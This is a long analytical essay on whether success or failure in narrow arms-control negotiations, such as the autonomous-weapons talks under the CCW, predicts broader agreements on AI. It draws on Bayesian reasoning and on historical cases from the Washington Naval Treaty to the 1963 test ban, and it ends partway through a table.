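# Whether success or failure on narrow arms-control issues predicts broader international agreements

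## What is being predicted, and from what

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, make, hold or use. Most arms-control agreements are narrow and deal with a single weapon, a single use of it or a single military practice. Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, for example, each have their own rules. Campaigners and researchers who want much wider agreements on artificial intelligence have looked to one narrow negotiation, on autonomous weapons, for signs of what is possible. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance,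 traces the first efforts to regulate AI globally to this military field, which helps explain why people treat the talks as a precedent.

Scharre and Lamberth, in a 2022 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, sort arms-control agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation treaties try to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans leave the technology open but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Limitation treaties allow production but cap the numbers, and a further group restricts how armies may use a weapon in war. States can put any of these into a binding treaty or a non-binding text, and some rules become customary law through what states do over time. Many agreements also need verification, which lets parties check that others are complying.

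### The dry-run argument

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Anthony Aguirre made the fullest case for treating the governance of autonomous weapons as a rehearsal, calling it a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

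Aguirre reasoned that AGI would require rival states and their militaries to cooperate, and he doubted that the methods and institutions for this would appear quickly or from nothing. They might grow out of existing work on AI at the OECD, in standards bodies or in the European Union. But those bodies mostly exclude military questions on purpose, because agreement is easier without them, so they give governments no practice with the conflicts of national interest that would dominate a dangerous AGI race. Talks on autonomous weapons do give that practice, and Aguirre thought they were also "the easiest possible opportunity for a 'win' in coordination amongst military powers".

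Aguirre gave three grounds for calling the win easy. AI researchers were overwhelmingly against an arms race in these weapons. When many leading researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, the principle against such a race scored highest. In one European poll, 73% of respondents supported a treaty to prohibit the weapons. And few if any arms manufacturers were yet profiting from the types a treaty might ban. Aguirre noted that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the poll and that public understanding was probably low. A larger difficulty is that researchers and the public have no vote in a disarmament conference. The evidence shows that few people outside government would resist a ban, but not how much the armed forces of the main powers want the weapons. Judging whether autonomous weapons are the easiest case therefore requires comparing them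 with other weapons limits.

The comparison between autonomous weapons and AGI rests on seven parallels. Races are natural and dangerous in both fields, since a competitor loses by falling behind and may also lose if the race leaves everyone less safe. Both fields are likely to involve secrecy and knowledge that is hazardous to publish, and both raise hard questions of moral responsibility. In both, early systems are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. Unpredictability and loss of control are also central to both, and Aguirre described how they could arise with autonomous weapons. A commander wants a predictable weapon, but when autonomous weapons fight one another, an enemy can exploit whatever is predictable. Designers then have a reason to make the weapons flexible and fast, until they react to each other too quickly for anyone to step in.

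The remaining two parallels concern the state and are looser than the rest. Aguirre wrote that military and national government involvement are both inevitable for autonomous weapons, but that for AGI military involvement is only possible and government involvement only likely. These two parallels probably matter most for a forecast about diplomacy, because technologies that fail in similar ways can still come before different ministries, with different firms lobbying and different things to trade.

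A reader's first objection in the comments on Aguirre's post concerned that gap. The reader saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science and engineering or on profitable services, and did not see why treaties about warfare would be the tool for that. Aguirre largely agreed that if AGI emerges in the private sector, with governments in a secondary role, work on autonomous weapons is less relevant and sets less of a precedent, and the OECD's kind of work matters more. He defended the weapons work as preparation for one scenario among several. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection, raises a related doubt by arguing that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. It proposes new models, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. If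 so, a weapons treaty would be practice for a kind of agreement that may never be used for AGI.

Blanchard and Goussac (2025) made a more modest version of the claim in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study that drew on confidential interviews with officials from every UN regional group. They called policy on these weapons a test of the international community's ability "to collectively govern emerging technologies of warfare", and expected the choices of the next few years to shape the regulation of military AI more broadly. Their forecast extends from one military technology to related ones, which involve the same defence ministries and often the same diplomats. Aguirre's extends from weapons to a general-purpose technology that companies sell to the public, so evidence for the SIPRI version may add little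 support for his.

### Narrow and broad

The narrow issue can also be defined more or less broadly. The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to SIPRI's, and to the UN wording in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), under which such systems identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Taken literally, that wording covers automated shipboard missile defences, which nobody had proposed to prohibit, as far as Aguirre knew. His institute sought a ban on lethal weapons directed at people. He worried less about systems that attack crewed vehicles and installations, and thought states should negotiate how to treat them. A ban on small anti-personnel drones and rules for every weapon with autonomous functions would both be agreements on autonomous weapons, but the second would restrict large militaries far more,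 so its success would be much stronger evidence that they are willing to accept limits. Disputes over what the term covers have also held up the talks, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?*.

"Broad" can mean three things.

An agreement can be broader in subject matter than one on autonomous weapons. It could cover military AI in general, including software that helps commanders choose targets, or, more broadly still, general-purpose AI, whatever its use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, deals with general-purpose AI, and the dangers it lists include faked content, cyberattacks and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of these have no counterpart in a negotiation about whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

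An agreement can be broad in membership. Thirty like-minded governments may sign a text that the main military powers ignore. Persuading another sixty governments to join is a different achievement from persuading those powers.

An agreement's obligations can also be more demanding. A declaration of principles constrains a government little, a binding prohibition constrains it more, and a prohibition with inspectors inside sensitive facilities constrains it further still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is towards the demanding end of this range. It combines the many mechanisms that its drafters think necessary to stop AI developers from seriously endangering humanity. As an example of how such a treaty might handle detail, it cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the specifics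 of inspection to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Agreements often become broader in one of these respects by becoming narrower in another. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct covers all advanced AI systems but is not binding. Aguirre's argument needs an agreement that is broad in all three respects, with rival powers accepting real constraints on a general technology. A voluntary declaration on military AI with many signatures would be broad only in subject and membership. The superintelligence treaty was drafted in the expectation that, in practice, different agreements would cover different parts of its text, so the "broad agreement" that people hope to predict might arrive as a series of narrower ones.

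### Degrees of success

Success needs the same care. A treaty can get some way and stop, and it is useful to think of a ladder with five rungs:

1. States agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.
2. Negotiators adopt a text.
3. Enough states ratify the text for it to enter into force.
4. The states that hold the weapon, or could soon build it, become members.
5. The members comply.

A good deal of diplomacy happens before treaty negotiations open. Under a 2023 decision, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) document on the CCW, the convention's group of governmental experts was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore work on wording for years without any government having accepted that the result would be a treaty. The CCW's review conference of November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations either. JURIST reported that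 it gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument whose legal form remains undecided.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that a treaty can do well on some of the upper rungs and badly on another. Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians, often children who mistake them for toys. The convention did well on the second and third rungs, since 111 states joined it, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University. It did badly on the fourth because the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Russia and Ukraine have both openly used cluster munitions in their war. This did not breach the convention because neither country had joined, so a treaty's members can comply fully while the weapon still kills people elsewhere.

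AMC Insights nonetheless presents the convention as a model for autonomous weapons, arguing that it created a norm and attached a stigma to use where there had been none. Aguirre's "win" would have to be different, since he wrote of coordination among military powers, which happens on the fourth rung. Suppose a hundred states adopted a treaty on autonomous weapons next year without the United States, Russia or China. That would be a successful rehearsal by the first standard but hardly a rehearsal at all by Aguirre's. The fourth rung is also the one that matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because only a few countries have companies able to build them.

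Compliance is hardest to judge from outside. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which reviews security agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, includes a case of non-compliance for each agreement it covers. This is a sensible precaution when collecting precedents, because a signed treaty is much easier to find than a violation. The draft superintelligence treaty comes with a similar caveat about its historical examples. A precedent shows that states can carry out a plan, but doesn't establish whether the plan will achieve its purpose.

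Blanchard and Goussac draw a distinction that applies at every rung of the ladder, between process (the forum, its rules and who takes part), outputs (such as a treaty, a code of conduct or a political statement) and outcomes (such as a change in what states do). Outcomes can come without the intended output, and they mention informal norms as one possibility. They also found that governments consider more options than they admit to in public, which makes the debate look like a choice for or against negotiating a binding treaty. Scoring the talks only as a success or failure repeats that simplification and discards much of the evidence.

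### Predicting and causing

Aguirre's phrase combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that a narrow result predicts a broad one. He calls autonomous weapons an "early test" in one of his headings, and a test gives information about something that already exists. The second is that a narrow result helps to cause a broad one, because a precedent, like the experience gained in a dry run, changes what happens next.

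The outcome of one negotiation can predict the outcome of another without causing it. Blanchard and Goussac attribute the slow progress on autonomous weapons to states' difficulty in specifying their concerns about the weapons, the limits of the available procedures, and eroded trust between states. If distrust were the main cause, it would also hinder a treaty on frontier AI, so the stalled weapons talks would be a fair sign of that treaty's poor prospects even if they had no influence on AI negotiators. Campaigners then could not improve the prospects of an AI treaty by forcing through a weapons treaty. If exceptional effort produced agreement on one issue while the distrust remained, that agreement would be a less reliable predictor of agreement on other issues.

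A narrow agreement can also affect later negotiations while revealing almost nothing about the political climate. A ban on a weapon that no army wants would pass in almost any climate, but it might still leave behind legal language, a secretariat and officials who know their counterparts, all of which a later and harder negotiation could use. The effect could equally be harmful. The reader who doubted that weapons treaties suit AGI also feared that this one would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for global rules on AI. Aguirre replied that he saw no reason to think goodwill was finite and that agreements seemed to him to make further agreements easier, though he allowed that goodwill might work more like a legislator's political capital. Neither of them offered evidence. Their disagreement is entirely about what the treaty would cause, so it would remain even if they agreed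 on how well the talks predict broader agreements.

A precedent's effects also depend on its content. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter objected to the section of Aguirre's post headed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, arguing that a ban on the weapons would set a precedent for banning AGI but would do little to help people who expect AGI to be built and want rules for building it safely. The commenter's reason was that AGI systems will have to make morally difficult decisions, and someone must work out how.

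People also have to carry experience from one field to the other. *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes much of the discussion of AI governance as taking place in separate expert communities, one of which is the military track, so a lesson learned in the CCW may never reach the officials who work on frontier models. The Future of Life Institute is an exception because it works in both fields. Another critic in the comments on Aguirre's post saw this as a risk, because the institute could lose people's trust by pressing for bad rules on weapons and then have less of it when it asked for rules on AI.

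## What a single success or failure reveals about shared conditions

When a narrow agreement and a broad one depend on the same political conditions, such as trust between rival governments, the success or failure of the narrow one is evidence about whether the broad one will succeed. Forecasters can partly calculate how much that evidence should change their forecast.

### How far one result should move a forecast

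A forecaster starts with the odds that a hypothesis is true. On learning a result, the forecaster multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before the result is known, and posterior odds are the odds afterward.

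Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a broad agreement is feasible, meaning that political conditions would let the main military powers accept binding limits on frontier AI. (All numbers here are illustrative.) States are also negotiating a ban on a weapon that few armies want. Governments would give up little by accepting the ban, so it has a 95% chance of success if the broad agreement is feasible and an 80% chance if it is not. If the ban succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and the odds of feasibility rise from 0.25 to about 0.30, a probability of about 23%. If the ban fails, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, and the probability drops to about 6%.

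Now suppose that the main powers already rely on the weapon. A ban has a 20% chance of success if the broad agreement is feasible and a 2% chance if it is not. Success multiplies the odds that the broad agreement is feasible by 10, raising the probability from 20% to about 71%. Failure multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82, and lowers the probability only to about 17%.

| Narrow issue | Result | Chance of that result beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Forecast for the broad agreement |
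| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Success | 83% | 1.19 | 20% → 23% |
| Easy | Failure | 17% | 0.25 | 20% → 6% |
| Hard | Success | 5.6% | 10 | 20% → 71% |
| Hard | Failure | 94.4% | 0.82 | 20% → 17% |

Which result is more informative depends on how hard the narrow issue is. The forecaster expected the easy ban to pass, so its failure would change the forecast more than its passing would. For the hard issue, success would change the forecast more, because the forecaster expected failure. Before the result is known, the forecaster can't expect it to raise the forecast on average. For each issue, the two possible forecasts, weighted by the chances in the third column, average to the original 20%.

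This creates a problem for the dry-run argument. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest win available among military powers. If he was right, a treaty would be weak evidence that a wider AI agreement is possible, and the lack of one after more than a decade of talks is a bad sign. If the weapons are a hard case because armed forces want them, the lack of a treaty is much weaker evidence against a wider agreement, and a treaty that bound the main powers would be strong evidence for one. A treaty therefore can't be both an easy win and strong evidence, although an easy win might still help to cause later ones.

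The two probabilities must also differ. If one government would block the hard treaty whatever the general climate, the treaty might have a 2% chance of success in both cases. Each likelihood ratio would then be exactly 1, and neither success nor failure would change the forecast.

Repeated failures also need careful interpretation. The 190 parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended their 2026 review conference without an agreed text, the third consecutive conference to do so, as Wan (2026) reported in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*. The third failure was less surprising after the first two. Multiplying three likelihood ratios as if they were independent evidence would also be a mistake, because the same disputes may have contributed to all three failures.

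Forecasters could replace the invented numbers with two real estimates of the chance of a wider AI treaty, one assuming that states conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons and one assuming that they do not. None of the works named so far contains such a pair. Even good estimates would not separate prediction from causation, because the first would include any effect, good or bad, that the weapons treaty itself had on the chance of a wider one.

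### Treaties that change little

Nobody knows the two probabilities, and the historical record is a poor guide to them because of a selection effect. States choose which treaties to make, so the issues on which they agree are not typical of the rest.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) built their argument on this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that future agreements would also need little enforcement, and that help, clarification and openness would deal with most lapses. Downs and colleagues agreed that states mostly comply but rejected that conclusion.

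"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" compares judging treaties by their compliance rates to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. A school board member finds that orchestras in a district that cut rehearsals by 75% make no more mistakes than those in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect its members to break, so high compliance may only show that states agreed to do what they already intended.

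Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth of cooperation as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They showed why depth matters with a simple model in which two states would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no treaty. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Answering cheating with two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat never to cooperate again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Shallow treaties can therefore hold with very little enforcement, so their record does not indicate whether deep ones will hold.

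Cold War arms control produced plenty of shallow treaties. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. The later SALT II treaty required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. These were easy issues, in the terms of the worked example. Two rivals could sign such treaties in almost any political climate, so their signatures were weak evidence about whether they could agree on harder issues.

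Some treaties were deeper. START, which the superpowers signed in 1991, cut the strategic nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitated to count it because the baseline for judging its depth was the Soviet Union's earlier arms production, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist. They thought trade was a better test because governments had deepened their trade commitments over several decades. Enforcement had also grown. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation against a state that breaks the rules became almost automatic, whereas its predecessor had used sanctions only once.

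A treaty's depth depends on what would have happened without it, and Downs and colleagues admitted that their ways of estimating this were crude. They also granted that their argument would fail if most important treaties deal with problems in which nobody gains by cheating.

Selection also affects which states join a treaty. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied all 109 states eligible to join a regional treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone. States with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which might lead them to want nuclear weapons, were less likely to ratify. Counting members therefore overstates how much restraint these treaties have produced.

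### Evidence that treaties do change behaviour

Other scholars hold that treaties constrain states as well as recording what those states already wanted. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) nonetheless acknowledged in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that selection bias was a "very real problem" in estimating how much treaties constrain states. Any estimate must separate a treaty's effect from what its members already wanted.

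In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to identify the NPT's effect on nuclear proliferation statistically. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the difficulty using hypothetical types of country. One type never wanted nuclear weapons and joins gladly. Another planned to build them, joins under pressure from its allies, and then finds that inspections and the threat of sanctions make the plan too risky. Both end up as members without nuclear weapons, and they are hard to tell apart because a government that once wanted the weapons has good reason to hide it.

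Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and other measures, and compared the two groups. Non-members had a 6.65% annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, nearly six times the 1.14% for members. If the matching works, the treaty itself accounts for much of the gap.

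The method may not work completely, because it can match countries only on things that researchers can observe, which exclude secret ambitions. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests showed that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Of the 13 earlier quantitative studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS rates Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

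If the estimate is roughly right, the NPT did more than record states' existing plans, and their agreement to it was better evidence that they were ready to accept limits than their agreement to SALT was. This does not refute Downs and colleagues, who thought deep cooperation needs enforcement support of the sort the NPT has. It comes with inspectors, and some powerful states have been willing to back it with sanctions or force. An AI agreement without any similar support would look more like the shallow treaties in their sample.

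### Agreements that arrive together

If agreements depend on shared political conditions, there should be many in good years and few in bad ones. A database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University allows a rough test. It covers agreements since 1817, and the centre's researchers released it in 2024 and extended it in 2025, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*.

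*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, uses the database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. (This is the analysis that recommends the cluster munitions convention as a model for autonomous weapons.) At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, members can only raise concerns. The largest of the four groups, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

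The agreements with independent verification cluster in time. States concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the last two was New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026.

Chance is a poor explanation for such a pattern. If the 17 agreements were independent and each was equally likely to fall in either decade, the probability that all of them would fall in the 1990s would be 1 in 2¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000. So they were almost certainly not independent, but they could have been related in several ways.

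Shared conditions could explain the cluster of agreements in the 1990s. Tefera and colleagues attribute it to mutual trust just after the Cold War, when rivals were also highly vulnerable to each other. But earlier agreements could also have made later ones easier, for example by training inspectors. One political decision can produce several related treaties, each of which counts separately in a database. And negotiators may have dealt with the subjects on which verified agreement was achievable, leaving the harder ones to their successors. Any of these last three explanations would produce the same cluster even without shared conditions.

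The 128 entries also cover only agreements that states reached, not negotiations that failed. Measuring how the chance of success changed would require a matching list of failed negotiations, because governments may have tried and failed in a decade without verified agreements, or they may have hardly tried.

The analysis was also done quickly. It came out of an April 2026 event for which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Research Sprint* (2026) invited teams of two to four students, researchers and practitioners to produce something like a blog post or a chart in two days. Some of the analysis's categories look loose. Tefera and colleagues reserve the highest level for verification by an independent body, yet they give SALT as an example, and the superpowers checked SALT mainly with their own satellites. The zero for the 2000s also depends on classification. The 2006 treaty that made Central Asia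 a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept international inspections, and another researcher might have counted it. Reclassifying cases like these would probably not remove a gap of 17 to none, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

Koubi's *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (1994), a statistical study of the years from 1816 to 1992, found that states tend to agree to limit arms when military build-ups are already slowing. The same conditions could therefore have both slowed the build-up and produced the agreement. Military spending did not stay lower beyond the short run after an agreement, but international conflict became significantly less frequent.

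*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis on treaties of 1816–1987, found that military spending tended to fall shortly before treaties that limit the level or quality of weapons, and to rise shortly before treaties that set humanitarian rules for war. Treaties that limit weapons also came in calmer times. This matters for the dry-run argument because many proposals on autonomous weapons are rules about how armies may fight, while a cap on frontier AI would limit the technology itself. If the old pattern still holds, the two may depend on different conditions, and success with one would be a weaker sign of success with the other.

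### What the shared condition might be

Even if a common cause explains the clusters, a forecaster still needs to know what it is. Tefera and colleagues point to trust. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues almost the opposite, that arms-control agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one state makes its rivals less sure how it will behave. She catalogued about 225 such agreements since 1713.

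Domestic political upheaval affects arms control differently between friends and enemies. States that expect each other to show restraint can manage without a formal agreement. If a change of leader or public unrest makes one of them doubt the other's restraint, it may want a written agreement with light reporting as a hedge. States that expect each other to cheat sign nothing unless upheaval in the rival state creates a real chance that it would now comply. They may then risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

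Vaynman opens with the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had noticed Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

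Trust usually builds slowly and may extend to many subjects, whereas uncertainty about a new leader concerns one rival and can disappear within a year or two as the leader's intentions become clear. On Vaynman's account, a narrow agreement would therefore be good evidence that the same states will soon reach another, but much weaker evidence for a global agreement ten years later.

Upheaval can also stop an agreement from taking effect. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 agreements to study why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. They found no significant relationship between this gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether a treaty was bilateral or multilateral. From individual cases and earlier research, they concluded that domestic politics matters most, and that a long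 wait for ratification makes it more likely that a change of government will undo the deal. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, at the end of the decade with 17 verified agreements. International conditions that help negotiators agree on a text may do little to help them get it ratified.

Historians can sometimes trace a common cause directly. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the 1963 test ban, the 1968 NPT and the 1972 SALT agreements were largely responses to worries Washington and Moscow shared about a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of the bomb to newly independent countries, and restless allies. In the NPT talks, the two governments were stuck on how far West Germany could share in NATO's nuclear weapons. Evidence in 1966 that India was moving towards a bomb persuaded both to compromise. The Soviet Union accepted a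 permanent West German place in NATO's nuclear planning, and the United States quietly dropped a plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet.

The negotiating history is better evidence for a common cause than a bar chart, because it shows what each side feared and when it gave way. But the cause was quite specific. The superpowers were protecting their own position against third countries, and each kept improving its weapons while it negotiated. That kind of willingness to compromise extends to other issues that involve the same fear, but perhaps not to issues that don't.

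### The naval treaties and the World Disarmament Conference

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. These were the five leading naval powers and the ships were central to their strength, so by the arithmetic above this was success on a hard issue. Downs and colleagues report that scholars regard the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms-control agreement ever made. A forecaster could reasonably have become much more hopeful about general disarmament after it was signed. In 1932 about sixty states met in Geneva for the World Disarmament Conference. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference ended in 1934 without a treaty.

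The earlier success was misleading partly because it had been partly competitive, and a government that signs a treaty to hold down a rival reveals little about its own willingness to disarm. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that states often use arms-control talks to gain an advantage over rivals, and warns against reading every negotiation as a sign of cooperation. The Washington treaty did have a stabilising aim, since it limited fortified bases as well as battleships to make attack across the Pacific harder. But the United States and Britain also held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs.

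The treaty had also left out cruisers, destroyers and submarines. When the United States tried to extend the limits to them in 1927, France and Italy declined to attend and the other three powers failed to agree. Those three agreed on limits in London in 1930. The original success was thus some guide to what the same navies might accept on closely related ships, but a much weaker guide to what sixty governments would accept on armies, aircraft and navies together.

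The Washington treaty's signatures and membership did not reveal how badly states complied with it. Downs and colleagues reasoned that selection distorts the record of violations less than the record of treaties, because the treaties that tempt states to cheat will produce more than their share of violations. The Washington treaty, deep and almost unenforced, had the worst compliance record that they knew of. They quote the historian Robert Kaufman, who wrote that the Japanese "broke the rules seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". The United States built two carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a 33,000-ton limit, and it failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

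None of this shows that shared conditions are unimportant. A year after the Disarmament Conference opened, the world was in a depression, Japan had seized Manchuria and Hitler was chancellor of Germany. Conditions had changed since 1922, so a result from that year was evidence only about conditions at that time. The same caution applies to using any weapons agreement reached now to predict the outcome of any AI agreement attempted in the 2030s.

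### The Geneva conference of 1925

The Geneva conference on the arms trade is harder to explain by political conditions, because the same delegations produced its narrow and broad agreements in the same six weeks. Its main product, a convention to supervise the international trade in arms, never entered into force. Its separate protocol against the use of gas and bacteriological weapons entered into force in February 1928, as NTI's *Geneva Protocol* and the UN's treaty records together show, and it now has 146 parties.

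At the Washington conference in 1922, the powers adopted a treaty that dealt with both submarines and poison gas. It never came into force because France objected to the submarine provisions and did not ratify. A forecaster could have mistaken this failure for a sign that states would not accept a ban on gas. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a history of the negotiations, the treaty still spurred on the League of Nations' study of chemical warfare and gave that work more legitimacy.

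When 44 delegations gathered in Geneva in May 1925, the proposals before them covered only conventional arms. The United States then suggested banning the export of gas for use in war. But the chemicals also had civilian buyers, so an export ban would have affected ordinary trade. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, describes this problem as an unexpected meeting with dual use. France instead proposed banning the use of gas in war, Poland had bacteriological weapons added, and the conference put the result in a separate protocol.

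Many governments could accept that protocol because it required little of them. It let them develop, make and store gas, and it had no inspectors. Some states reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first, or against states outside the protocol. Even so, Japan did not ratify until 1970 or the United States until 1975, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s although it was a party. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, this was a shallow agreement, and its success was a poor predictor of whether the arms-trade convention would succeed.

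That convention would have affected a profitable peacetime trade, and no exporter wanted to accept its rules while competitors stayed outside. Britain ratified it only on condition that specified other countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, did the same, a minister told the House of Commons, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. In another answer recorded there, the foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, said Britain had asked for a conference to bring the convention into force. The League's Council had postponed the matter until preparations for the World Disarmament Conference were complete. Henderson later presided over the disarmament conference, and the arms-trade convention was still not in force when the conference broke up.

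## Whether a partial agreement helps or delays a wider one

A first agreement can also change the chance of a second, which political scientists call spillover. Twice during the Cold War, governments banned what was easier to agree on and left the harder part for later. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in 1972 they banned biological weapons but not chemical ones. Both times, they needed decades to agree on the rest.

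### How a first agreement can help or hinder

Besides legal language and personal contacts, a treaty that requires verification can provide instruments, agreed procedures and trained people for a later treaty. Each side also learns whether the other keeps its promises, at a stage when misjudging this would do relatively little harm.

Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other specialists and came to see arms-control treaties as parts of one long conversation. Most take years or decades to prepare, and even a partly successful treaty may be a necessary step towards another. Bennett thinks trust makes the process smoother but is not essential. People who have spent their careers on such treaties may be inclined to think that each one helps lead to another. Bennett also chose the ten treaties for close study partly for their ratifications and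 compliance, which favours treaties that worked.

A first agreement can also make a second harder to reach. The public may stop asking for more once the most visible part of the problem is gone. Rivals can move their effort into whatever is still legal, which gives the laboratories and military units doing that work a reason to keep it legal. A government may also win over domestic opponents of the first agreement by promising to go no further.

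A partial agreement can make a wider one less likely at first and more likely later. Suppose, for illustration, that states with no partial agreement have a 5% chance each year of concluding a wide one. A partial agreement calms the public, which cuts that chance to 3% a year for ten years, but it also builds up expertise, which raises the chance to 8% a year from then on. After ten years, the probability that states have concluded the wide agreement is 26% with the partial one and 40% without it. After thirty years, it is 86% with the partial one and 79% without it. The probability becomes higher with the partial agreement only after about sixteen and a half years, so two people who accept all of these numbers could still disagree about whether to sign it if one of them thinks the wide agreement is needed within a decade.

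### The 1963 test ban

In October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. In August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground.

Fallout had created much of the public pressure for a test ban. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Alexander Akalovsky, an American official at the talks, recalled pressure in 1958 to at least stop atmospheric tests. His interview was collected by ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy. By banning atmospheric tests, the partial ban addressed the complaint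 most people had.

The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check them. An explosion in the air spreads debris that other countries can collect from far away, but a buried one mainly sends out seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union and later considered 8 to 10 enough. By early 1963 President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three.

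The two sides therefore seem to have differed by as few as two inspections a year. But they had not agreed on how an inspection would work, and Khrushchev disliked the idea of allowing them. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs, in which he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that on 2 July 1963 he withdrew the offer of inspections and stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban. The three governments agreed on a text later that month.

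The yearly counts in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* make it possible to see what happened to testing:

| Countries and period | Tests in the atmosphere or under water | Tests underground |
| --- | --- | --- |
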